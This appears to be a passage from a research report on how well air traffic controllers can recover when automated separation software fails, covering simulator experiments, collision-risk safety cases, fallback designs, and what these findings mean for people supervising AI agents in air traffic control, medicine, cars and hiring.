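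The lower-degree system highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths. Some of these pairs would conflict and others would just miss each other, so the student had to judge each one. The higher-degree system climbed one aircraft of a conflicting pair as soon as the student had accepted both. There were 30 conflicts and 18 near misses. Both systems failed on the same six conflicts, which the student had to find and resolve unaided.

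Students with the higher-degree system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, a moderate difference (0.46 standard deviations). In the head-on example, a 12-second delay would reduce separation by about 0.8 miles if one aircraft turned. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved (*p* = 0.14).

The result fits the idea that judging highlighted pairs keeps a person engaged with the traffic. Another explanation is that students with the lower-degree system needed less evidence before intervening, which would also make them act sooner on real conflicts. Consistent with this, they raised significantly more false alarms about near misses.

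Every group used automation in the main scenarios, so the experiment cannot show whether either system made recovery worse than working by hand throughout. The students had also just spent an hour judging pairs of aircraft and half an hour controlling traffic manually, so any difference between the groups reflects how they were working at the time, not skills lost over months.

### Workload, fatigue and trust

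Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether a person's state before the automation failed could predict a poor recovery. Every three minutes they paused the task and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. They compared each student's last two ratings before each failure with that student's average.

Students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them, and more likely when their trust was higher than usual. A one-point rise in workload divided the odds by 1.75, a one-point rise in fatigue divided them by 1.40, and a one-point rise in trust multiplied them by 1.36. For a student who normally resolves 80 per cent, a one-point rise means resolving about 70 per cent if it is in workload, 74 per cent if in fatigue and 84 per cent if in trust. In the combined analysis,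 none of these changes predicted how quickly students responded.

The effect of workload doesn't fit well with the usual explanation of the trade-off, which is that people using highly automated systems have too little to do and lose track of the task. In this study, feeling busier than usual made recovery worse with both systems. Average workload was only slightly lower with the higher-degree system, and the difference was not statistically significant.

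The finding on trust seems to contradict the group's 2022 study, in which 102 students used the same higher-degree system. In that study, a one-point rise in a person's trust slowed their response to a missed conflict by about 10 seconds, especially among people who already trusted the automation more than others did, which would fit complacency. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust in the 2025 study may have meant that students had learned to predict the aid's mistakes.

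The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the 2022 result concerned speed and the 2025 result concerned how many conflicts people resolved. Among the 2025 students with the higher-degree system, trust predicted neither speed nor the number of conflicts resolved. The benefit of trust was clear only with the lower-degree system, although a direct test found no reliable difference between the two systems in how people's states affected recovery. The 2025 study did not reproduce the 2022 finding about trust and speed, or another 2022 finding that people who were less tired than average responded faster as they grew more tired.

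The combined 2025 analysis tested 16 main effects of people's states, and four were significant, all on the number of conflicts resolved. Chance alone would produce about one, so the pattern probably isn't all noise. But the 2022 result, unlike the 2025 one, would have justified a system that gave a controller more to do whenever trust rose.

### The dispute over trained operators

Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts, and students in a simple simulation may not behave like people who have done a job for years. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, had come to doubt that such findings carried over to complex work. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, list simulator experiments from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway going back to 1997.

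In a 2018 reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technical systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and that their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. They would rather build design principles from observations of such systems than predict performance from laboratory data. If fully accepted, this argument also limits what a nuclear simulator can show about air traffic control. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) had defended the trade-off model as useful to designers, with some simplifications and elaborations.

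Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the model with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the model predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

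Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, and gave five reasons:

- **The automation never failed.** The "failure" was a valve in the plant that would not close, while the support system kept working.
- **The awareness test measured something else.** It asked operators how important various plant readings were, which partly tests general knowledge of the plant. It did not ask what the readings were at that moment.
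- **The operators' own ratings agreed with the model.** Crews were asked about being out of the loop, and their answers showed a reliable trend in the predicted direction, which Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted.
- **The sample was small.** There were eight crews in each condition.
- **There was no measure of routine performance,** so the experiment could not test whether gains in normal work came with losses after a failure.

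The objection about the valve is the most serious. The equivalent in air traffic control would be an aircraft that ignores its clearance while the resolver works normally. A controller with good automation might well handle that better than one without it, but we could infer little from that about what happens when the resolver itself misses a conflict.

The small sample also makes a null result on recovery weak evidence. If the effect on recovery were as large as in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, and crews performed moderately consistently across conditions, a comparison of two conditions with eight crews would detect it only about one time in five. But low power cannot easily explain the rise in awareness, so that result depends on whether the test measured awareness.

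In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning respond to each of the five criticisms, correct what they regard as a misrepresentation of their work, and keep their sceptical conclusion. They return to the definition of failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that researchers have not explained clearly which failures are suitable for testing these predictions, and that definitions that are too narrow or too broad limit what a model can explain. They support this with three aviation safety events that do not fit the narrow definition.

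The point is fair, because several failures in separation assurance are also hard to classify. In the climbing airliner example, the resolver worked as designed but missed the conflict because it used a wrong altitude. A model that applies only when the software stops would not cover that case, although the controller still has to recover from it. However, the nuclear experiment still did not test failed automation, because the support system gave the crews no errors to detect.

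Some evidence of the trade-off comes from professionals. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wing or tail. One aid identified the kind of icing, and the other also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the loss was greater with the aid that gave recommendations. The study tested wrong advice, not missed events or outages, so it supports only part of the model.

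### What would settle it for controllers

An experiment to settle this question for controllers would need certified controllers, traffic as dense as the automation is meant for, and failures of the automation itself. It should compare at least two degrees of automation in the same traffic, such as software that suggests resolutions and software that sends them. In NASA's 2007 study, people who approved suggested resolutions at 3x traffic had about as many losses of separation as the automated resolver working alone. Having a person approve resolutions may therefore be feasible even at that density, at least if the person has no other duties.

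Researchers would also have to measure routine performance, because worse recovery does not always mean more losses of separation. As an invented example, suppose a controller using the lower degree of automation fails to resolve 5 in every 1,000 conflicts the software points out, and catches 90 per cent of those the software misses. With the higher degree, the software resolves every conflict it finds, but the controller catches only 70 per cent of those it misses.

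| Share of conflicts the software finds | Unresolved per 10,000, lower degree | Unresolved per 10,000, higher degree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 98 | 150 |
| 99% | about 60 | 30 |

With these numbers, the higher degree of automation is safer once the software finds more than about 97.6 per cent of conflicts, even though the controller recovers less well. That threshold would change if controllers become much worse at catching misses when misses are rare, which the experiment would need to test.

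Rare failures are the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment, because each controller can be surprised only once. In the Australian experiment, the software failed on one conflict in five. Manzey and colleagues review experiments in which people were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid if they had never seen it fail.

One response per person is a much noisier measure than an average of six. In Griffiths and colleagues' data, about 85 per cent of the variation in response times was between the same person's responses to different failures. With a single failure each, the difference they found would shrink from 0.46 standard deviations to about 0.25, and an experiment would need roughly 250 controllers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Giving everyone the same conflict would reduce that number, and so would a larger effect, which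 a real surprise might have compared with six expected failures. Even so, several air navigation providers would probably have to run the experiment together, putting the same unannounced failure into their refresher courses and randomly assigning controllers to one of the two degrees of automation.

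## Can a safety case count on the controller as backup?

Nobody has run an experiment of that size, yet the builders of automated separation assurance would have to show that it is safe before it controlled real traffic. They would do this in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If they rely on the controller to catch the software's failures, they have to state how often the controller will succeed.

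### How the controller enters the calculation

A mid-air collision in automated airspace takes several failures in a row. The software leaves a conflict unresolved, and the controller does not resolve it either. The two aircraft are on course to hit each other and not just to pass too close. Finally, the collision avoidance systems on board and the pilots' own lookout both fail. If these failures are independent, their probabilities multiply:

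collisions per flight hour = *c* × *p* × (1 − *s*) × *g* × *a*

Here *c* is the number of conflicts per flight hour, *p* is the share the software leaves unresolved, and *s* is the share of those that the controller resolves. *g* is the share of the remaining conflicts that would end in a collision, and *a* is the chance that the onboard defences fail.

As an invented example, suppose that there is one conflict per flight hour, that one unresolved conflict in 100 is a collision course, and that onboard defences fail one time in 20. If the regulator allows one collision per billion flight hours, *p* × (1 − *s*) can be at most two in a million. The last column of the table shows how many test conflicts the software would have to resolve without failure to demonstrate the required reliability with 95 per cent confidence.

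| Share the controller resolves | Conflicts the software may leave unresolved | Test conflicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 75% | 1 in 125,000 | 375,000 |
| None | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |

If the controller's success rate falls from 99 to 75 per cent, the software has to be 25 times as reliable, and a further fall to zero requires it to be only four times as reliable again. The few alert controllers in NASA's 2008 simulation succeeded three times in four. Controllers like them would therefore relax the reliability requirement only about fourfold, though the sample is so small that the factor might be anywhere between about two and nine.

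A 99 per cent success rate would help far more, but demonstrating it would take about 300 controllers who each recovered from one unexpected failure.

Demonstrating the software's reliability is also difficult. In *An Aircraft Separation Algorithm with Feedback and Perturbation*, White called it an open question whether anyone can realistically show that such algorithms meet the FAA's safety requirements. He showed this for one algorithm in a local setting, with feedback control and turbulence. He estimated that his method could handle a problem 1,000 to 10,000 times as complex, which would still not cover every detail of a global analysis.

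### What the published analyses assumed

Several teams have estimated the collision risk of the Advanced Airspace Concept, the concept behind NASA's simulations. *Safety analysis for advanced separation concepts* (Andrews, Erzberger and Welch, 2006) used a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysis covered normal operation, aircraft that depart from their clearances because of an information or control fault, and interruptions of service. According to Thipphavong, in *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, the results suggested that the concept could reach the safety levels expected in 20 to 30 years if designers added suitable safety features.

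In 2010, Blum, Thipphavong and colleagues simulated the concept component by component and found that it met the target for automated separation. Each run needed ten billion trials and about 16 hours. Thipphavong's version split the problem into nine smaller simulations, took about an hour, and gave risk estimates within about 10 per cent of the slower method's.

Each trial began with two aircraft on course for a near mid-air collision, which Thipphavong defined as passing within 500 feet vertically and 100 feet horizontally. The main resolver tried to prevent it first, then TSAFE, then the onboard collision avoidance systems, and finally the pilots by eye. Thipphavong took most of the failure probabilities from earlier studies and assumed the rest. The 30 per cent probability that the pilots would fail to see and avoid the other aircraft came from Andrews and colleagues. On average, a collision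 occurred once in about 100 million trials, or once every 246 years. These figures imply that roughly 400,000 pairs of aircraft a year would be heading for a near mid-air collision if nothing intervened.

The controller is not one of the four layers. In the simulation, controllers cannot resolve a conflict that the software has missed, so *s* in the formula above is zero. This value comes from the structure of the model, not from measurements of controllers.

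Leaving the controller out could make the estimate too pessimistic. About 93 per cent of the simulated near mid-air collisions involved an aircraft that the ground system could not locate. Thipphavong noted that when an aircraft's transponder fails, its raw radar echo still appears, and a controller could use it to find and resolve a conflict. But the echo does not show the aircraft's height, and the controller would have to notice it among dozens of other aircraft.

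The model may also depend implicitly on controllers. It counts only component failures in the last eight minutes before the near mid-air collision, because it assumes that monitoring systems will have detected any earlier failures and that these will have been dealt with. In practice, a controller might have to deal with them.

Thipphavong then changed some of the inputs to see how much the answer depended on them:

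| Change to the model | Average years between collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 246 |
| Transponders fail 10 times as often | 157 |
| Transponders fail 100 times as often | 10 |
| Conflict detection fails 10% more often | 227 |
| Conflict detection fails 20% more often | 101 |
| Pilots fail to see and avoid 50% of the time, up from 30% | 141 |

Some of this variation is noise. The estimated time between near mid-air collisions rose from 87 years to 155 when Thipphavong raised the probability that one becomes a collision, even though that probability cannot affect how often they occur.

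The effect of conflict detection is probably real, because the software checks for a conflict every 30 seconds and has about 15 chances to find it. If each check fails 20 per cent more often, the probability that all 15 fail rises about fifteenfold.

This calculation also exposes a weakness in the model, which treats each check as a fresh chance to find the conflict, with a probability of detection that depends only on how far ahead the conflict is. For the climbing airliner, the wrong altitude in the computer would cause all 15 checks to miss the conflict. The model's figures imply that both programs miss a conflict about three times in 100 million. In NASA's three-hour simulations, the software detected conflicts at the last minute or not at all in 27 of about 1,450 cases, or nearly 2 per cent. Those runs used prototype software and counted losses of the 5-mile separation, which are harder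 to detect than collision courses, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a rate several hundred thousand times higher than the model's.

In *Safety and sensitivity analysis of the advanced airspace concept for nextgen*, Shortle, Sherry and colleagues (2012) modelled the same concept with a dynamic event tree, which works forwards from a malfunction to its possible consequences. The model was part of a wider study of how safety trades off against capacity.

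### Why the probabilities may not multiply

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Volovoi (2011), in *A Conceptual and Computational Framework for Identifying and Predicting the Performance*, reworked the same model to account for components the layers share. The main resolver, TSAFE and the airborne collision avoidance system all need working transponders. TSAFE and the airborne system use the same cockpit speaker, and both ground programs need the two aircraft's positions. Volovoi warned that ignoring these dependencies can make a system look safer than it is.

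Controllers also usually see the same radar data as the software and rely on its alerts, so one fault can affect both. Suppose the controller resolves 99 per cent of the conflicts that the software fails on, but one software failure in 100 has a cause that also stops the controller from acting, such as a loss of surveillance. The controller then misses about 2 per cent of software failures instead of 1 per cent, which roughly doubles the collision risk. If the controller succeeds only 75 per cent of the time, the same shared cause adds only about 3 per cent to the risk. Shared causes therefore matter more when the safety case claims a higher success rate for the controller.

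The controller's success rate also depends on the kind of failure. Suppose the system announces nine in ten of its failures, and the controller resolves 99 per cent of these but only half of the silent ones. The overall success rate is then about 94 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the unresolved failures are silent. An average from a simulation in which the system announces most failures would not show this. An FAA working group on separation standards called for a consistent, credible way to account for how people respond to rare events.

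Another problem is that *s* may depend on *p*. If engineers make the software ten times as reliable, but the controller's success rate falls from 99 to 90 per cent because failures are so rare, the risk is unchanged. The laboratory studies suggest that controllers check less when an aid is reliable, but nobody has measured how much their success rate falls when failures are years apart.

In its 1998 report, the National Research Council panel also distrusted precise reliability figures. The uncertainty in an estimate very close to 0 or 1 is usually large relative to the chance of failure, and analysts cannot foresee every cause. The panel doubted anyone would have predicted that a construction worker with a backhoe would cut power to New York's approach control facility. It considered human and software reliability extremely difficult to estimate.

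The panel still saw a use for such models, because they can show which assumptions matter. It cited a 1981 study of nuclear power by Hall and others, who assumed a rate of human error rather than trying to find the true one. They then recalculated the risk with different multiples of that rate to see when human error made a large difference.

In the invented example, the controller hardly matters to the safety case if the software leaves no more than 1 conflict in 500,000 unresolved, because the system then meets the target without help. If the software leaves 1 in 5,000 unresolved, the case depends entirely on the controller resolving 99 per cent of them, a success rate that nobody has demonstrated. A controller who succeeds 75 per cent of the time relaxes the requirement on the software only fourfold, so it seems better to leave the controller out of the calculation, as the Monte Carlo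 analyses did, and treat any conflicts they catch as extra margin.

### Keeping traffic low enough for manual control

A provider could limit traffic to what controllers can separate by hand. The National Research Council panel came close to this position in 1998, in both its advice to limit the automation of uncertain decisions and its model of recovery.

This option gives up most of the extra capacity that automation is meant to provide. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) cites an FAA forecast that commercial traffic at US en-route centres would grow by 2.4 per cent a year until 2032, or about 60 per cent over 20 years. The forecast predates the pandemic, but it shows how much growth a fixed limit might prevent.

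The limit would also have to be lower than what a practised controller can handle, because a controller who has only been monitoring may have lost skill and awareness of the traffic. Centres now restrict traffic only after an outage, which reduces capacity much less but does not protect against a single missed conflict.

### Adding an independent automatic layer

Another option is to have a separate program resolve the conflict in the last minutes, so that safety does not depend on the controller reacting in time. Heinz Erzberger and Karen Heere argued for this in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*. Their paper describes a program, TSAFE, that alerts the controller when a conflict is less than two minutes from loss of separation. Until one minute remains, the controller can tell TSAFE to resolve the conflict, block it from doing so, or wait. If the controller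 has done nothing by then, TSAFE sends its own manoeuvre, which overrides the controller's latest instruction.

Erzberger and Heere also wanted to change who is responsible for a loss of separation. Controllers would generally not be to blame if TSAFE failed to resolve a conflict that the system had detected late, and they would not face a penalty for deliberately leaving a conflict to TSAFE. They would be responsible if their own instruction in the last minute caused the loss. Erzberger and Heere argued that rare, urgent events suit automation and that controllers would lose little skill because they would still manage the rest of the traffic.

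Sanchez, Krumbholz and Silva, in *Controller-Automation Interaction in NextGen*, made a broader argument against using the controller as a backup. To check the software properly, a controller would have to confirm every predicted conflict and search for any the software missed, which takes almost as much work as controlling the traffic manually. They wanted controllers to contribute information the software lacks. For example, a controller might reject a safe speed change because the destination airport is about to switch runways and the aircraft will need a different route. This division of work depends on the software being reliable, which Sanchez and colleagues assumed.

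An independent layer reduces capacity the least of the three options. Thipphavong cites computer simulations in which the main resolver handled up to three times current traffic. Erzberger and Heere hypothesized that lower workload would let controllers handle more aircraft.

Software also has little time to act in the last minute. In the head-on example, an instruction sent one minute before loss of separation is too late if only one aircraft turns. If both turn, there are about six seconds to spare, but a message sent through the radar's data link can wait up to 12 seconds for the antenna to come round. A steeper turn or a faster crew response could make up the shortfall.

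TSAFE is also only partly independent of the main resolver. Erzberger and Heere designed it to work without the resolver's complex trajectory software, but Thipphavong notes that both programs rely on the same data. A faulty position report or, if TSAFE uses flight plans, a wrong altitude entry could cause errors in both. If both ground programs stopped, controllers would have to separate dense traffic with no recent practice.

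### Improving the controller's alerts and displays

Researchers at NASA Ames gave the controller a larger role and tried to make that role easier. In August 2012, Cabrall and colleagues tested a display that dimmed routine traffic and expanded an aircraft's label only when the controller needed to act. A conflict list showed the time left and whether the software was working on a solution, had sent one, or had passed the problem to the controller. The display could show conflicts ten minutes ahead, but the software did not act until eight minutes or less remained, so controllers had time to look at a conflict first. They could also block the software from sending changes to a particular aircraft.

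Five FAA managers with current radar qualifications worked as radar controllers in six 40-minute runs at about twice current traffic, with well over 30 aircraft in a sector at peak times. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that the arrangement worked at this density. Some controllers intervened often while others mostly left the software alone, which suggests a single success rate would describe neither group well.

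The evidence for this option therefore goes up to about double the traffic density, in short runs with a few participants. TSAFE still sent its own turns two minutes before loss of separation, so the design did not rely on the controller alone. Better alerts also help only with conflicts the software has found, unless they leave the controller enough attention to search for the rest.

Giving the controller more authority also adds ways for things to go wrong. When a controller blocked changes to an aircraft, the block stayed in place until the same controller lifted it or handed the aircraft over, so a forgotten block could leave a later conflict unresolved. In the 2010 simulations, controllers' errors and clashes between their instructions and the software's contributed to some of the losses of separation. A safety case that counts on controllers to catch conflicts therefore has to subtract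 the number they would cause.

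## Do the findings apply to people supervising AI?

The separation software in all these experiments followed rules that engineers had written. Air navigation providers are now testing AI agents for the same work, and people supervise other kinds of AI in hospitals, cars and hiring offices. The findings on recovery apply much better to some of these people than to others, depending mainly on how much of the work they still do themselves and whether the work can wait.

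### AI agents in a trainee's exam

The most detailed tests come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has built a digital twin of UK airspace, a computer model in which an agent can control simulated aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two agents in this model. Hawk follows a decision tree based on interviews with controllers and instructors. Falcon plans a route and heights for each aircraft, then repeatedly adjusts the plans to find efficient ones that keep the aircraft apart. Neither agent learned its rules from data.

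NATS instructors graded each of the two agents on three half-hour simulations, the final exercises of the first course for trainee controllers. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors.

| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
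| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

In their comments on safety, the assessors reported no loss of separation by either agent. They failed both because NATS teaches trainees to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart without further instructions. For Hawk, they counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

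This standard matters for recovery. Suppose an agent clears an aircraft to climb through the height of another, intending to stop the climb later. If the agent fails first, the controller inherits a conflict. If it had cleared the aircraft only to a safe height below the other, its failure would leave nothing urgent to resolve. The earlier estimate that a failed resolver would leave about eight quiet minutes assumed that the software cleared aircraft only to safe heights.

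The grades are somewhat rough. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs, some completed by agents and some by trainees. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, which is moderate agreement. The instructors were as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

Software can also run short of time. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS said the team limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning, which contributed to its failure.

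### What controllers made of the agents

A controller supervising an agent has to judge whether odd behavior is harmless or the start of a failure. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched the agents Hawk and Falcon. The display showed which other aircraft the agent had treated as relevant to each flight, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

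The display helped controllers find some errors of judgement. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster and gained just a mile every five minutes. In another case, controllers could not work out why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own route. They found Falcon harder to interpret because it showed plans for many flights at once.

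These findings are preliminary, and the researchers did not test whether controllers would have caught a dangerous mistake. But they suggest that if an agent often does things that are odd but safe, controllers may learn to let odd instructions pass, much as false alarms teach them not to expect a real conflict. Some controllers instead became more negative about the agent each time it failed to plan early, which might make them check more or ignore it altogether.

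For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) conducted interviews and observed two UK operations rooms to study how controllers decide when to rely on their existing tools. Controllers learn from experience and from colleagues where a tool tends to go wrong, and they check one tool against another. They are trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

An agent may be harder to learn in this way because its developers keep changing it. Between January and August 2025, Hawk's developers changed it to identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. A controller who knew how the January version behaved would have had to relearn some of that.

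Procter and Rouncefield describe two possible jobs for an agent. It could recommend instructions to a controller who runs the sector, or it could run the sector while the controller supervises and intervenes. They link the supervisory role to a risk that controllers lose skills. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to remain qualified, so the UK would also have to decide whether hours spent watching software count.

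### What happens if the AI stops

The fallback differs between projects. In the magazine *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe Bluebird's plan for a 2026 trial with live data from NATS's centre at Swanwick. The data would flow only out of the operations room, and the agent would instruct simulated copies of the aircraft while human controllers handled the real ones.

The trial would be safe because nobody would have to take over if the agent failed, but for the same reason it could not show how well a takeover works. Its results would also become harder to interpret once the agent and the controller gave different instructions. The simulated and real aircraft would then be in different places, and the digital twin would have to predict how the real aircraft would have flown had it followed the agent's instructions.

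A digital twin makes it easier to test the software than the controller, who has to work in real time. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes running simulations in parallel and faster than real time. Researchers could in principle put an agent through the 1.5 million conflicts that the earlier example required for software with no human backup, although the result would be only as good as the model of the aircraft.

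Maastricht's planned system, ARGOS, would go beyond giving advice and separate basic traffic on its own. Slides from the centre, known as MUAC, also list automated decision support in complex situations as an objective. They describe full automation as the system supervising itself with the help of a few engineers. Carvell and colleagues note that the ARGOS prototype uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead of the latest AI techniques.

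The supplier Frequentis describes Maastricht's fallback as a second system that mirrors the controller's main working position. This protects against the loss of a display, but the controller at the mirrored position still has to know how to separate the traffic.

In the United States, a failure of the FAA's SMART tool would leave people more time to respond because the tool plans hours, days or weeks ahead. If it failed, managers could return to their older planning methods while controllers kept aircraft apart as before. SMART does not replace the usual response to a sudden outage. On the day the FAA launched it, the agency paused flights across the Northeast after a construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey, FedScoop reported.

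### What the rules ask of the overseer

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers the first two levels of its three-level scheme. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 the two work as a team. Level 3 is more advanced automation. An agent that only recommended instructions would be Level 1, while one that ran a sector under supervision would be Level 2 or 3, depending on how much authority the controller kept. The level defines who decides, but it isn't evidence that the controller could take over in two minutes.

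Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. According to the *National Law Review* in July 2026, an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. The Act affects civil aviation indirectly, because the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

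Article 14 requires a way to stop the system safely, such as a stop button, but in dense traffic stopping the resolver creates an emergency. The article sets no recovery time or success rate, and it does not require a test in which the system fails without warning.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a more detailed account of what oversight should achieve. They define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding forms of it:

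- **Handover.** The person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as a controller must after an outage.
- **Error detection.** The person identifies a bad output and decides whether to override it, as a controller must when the resolver sends a faulty turn.
- **Synergy.** The person relies on good outputs and corrects bad ones, up to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

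Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who monitors a system, what signals they have and what they can do about a problem, and apply it to air traffic control. Completing the template could show that a controller has no signal for a missed conflict. It does not require a measured recovery rate, and they acknowledge that compliance with rules on oversight is hard to test.

In the air traffic control example, the main measure of success is the number and severity of safety incidents. This measure is a weak test of the controller as a backup when software failures are rare. If the software misses two conflicts in a year and the controller has only a 50% chance of catching each one, the year still has a one-in-four chance of passing without a loss of separation.

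### Taking over a car

Drivers of automated cars face a similar problem. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers in a simulator took to resume control at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. As with the controllers in the FAA's 1992 simulations, the slowest responses matter more than the typical ones.

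Taking hold of the wheel is also only the start of recovery. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably again. A controller may likewise resolve one conflict with a single instruction before having a picture of the whole sector.

The driver's task is easier in that the road ahead is in view and the car usually signals the driver to take over. When the automation misses a conflict, nothing prompts the controller, and the conflict may be between any two of dozens of aircraft. But a driver may have only seconds before a collision, while a controller normally has minutes.

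### What carries over and what does not

Three of the difficulties in this report are not specific to aviation: people are poor at watching for rare failures, lose practice at work that a machine does for them, and may have little time to respond when a failure comes. Gaube and colleagues list the first two among general obstacles to overseeing AI. They also cite a study of endoscopists whose skills may have declined after they began using AI.

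Whether time is short varies a great deal between tasks. Gaube and colleagues' examples can be compared on this point and on how the overseer would find out that something was wrong:

| Task the AI does | Can the work wait if the AI fails? | What can reveal a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Advising on aircraft conflicts | No, the aircraft keep moving | The distance between aircraft, compared with a fixed minimum |
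| Adjusting insulin doses | Not for long, but the patient can switch to manual dosing | Glucose readings and symptoms such as shakiness |
| Finding bleeding in a head scan | Briefly at most | A radiologist's own reading of the scan |
| Scoring recorded job interviews | Usually | A manager's own assessment, or job performance much later |

A hiring manager who doubts an AI's score has time to ignore it and watch the interview, so the studies of response time hardly apply. The studies of missed conflicts still do, because the manager has to doubt the score first. Managers with many applicants can fail to question a wrong score, just as controllers with crowded radar displays can miss a conflict.

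The insulin system is closer to automated separation assurance. It often adjusts doses while the patient sleeps, a failure can become dangerous before anyone notices, and the body needs insulin continuously. But patients normally still enter their meals and request the mealtime doses, so they keep practising part of the task. The person in charge may also be a parent with no medical education, whereas a controller must pass exams and keep a licence.

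Air traffic control has an unusually clear rule for when something has gone wrong, because aircraft must stay at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. People supervising AI that reads scans or assesses job interviews have no equivalent rule. Even in air traffic control, keeping the minimum separation is not enough for safe work, since both agents in the Bluebird exams failed on safety without losing separation.

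Learned systems may also make mistakes that are harder to recognise. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared the output of language models with what human controllers said, using measures of text similarity and a second model that scored seven operational qualities. The models reliably reproduced the form of controllers' speech but fell short on its operational content. An instruction to climb to the wrong height sounds as professional as the correct one, so a supervisor has to check it against the traffic. Conventional software can also fail silently, as it did with the climbing airliner, but engineers can usually trace a fault in a written rule or a wrong entry more easily than an error in a learned model.

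### Aviation as a warning and as a success

Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from aviation, and Gaube and colleagues draw both. In their main argument, they cite Bainbridge and Endsley on the concern that using AI may erode the expertise people need to oversee it. They also warn that an organisation can create an illusion of control by making someone responsible for oversight without giving them the means to prevent harm. Erzberger and Heere's proposal on blame for late conflicts would avoid a similar unfairness.

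Their air traffic control example is much more optimistic. They write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" there, and that many organisations have basic backup systems with just enough functions to let all aircraft land safely. Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, also played down the danger of SMART in comments to WWNO, on the grounds that human controllers will still separate the aircraft.

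The record of recovery from real outages supports the optimistic view, but only for controllers who had been doing the job themselves. Controllers still normally work this way. Carvell and colleagues point out that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions, and in Gaube and colleagues' example, oversight is part of the continuous work of controlling. The warnings come mainly from experiments in which people watched rather than controlled, or software did part of their work.

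A radiologist who reads every scan and uses the AI as a second opinion is therefore like today's controller. One who looks only at the scans the AI flags is closer to a controller supervising a resolver, and would have little chance of catching a bleed the AI missed. Aviation's good safety record does not show that the second arrangement is safe.

Gaube and colleagues write that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, and that these systems may need guardrails that developers build in before deployment. This resembles the argument for TSAFE, and a guardrail that relied on the same data as the agent it restrains would have the same weakness as TSAFE.
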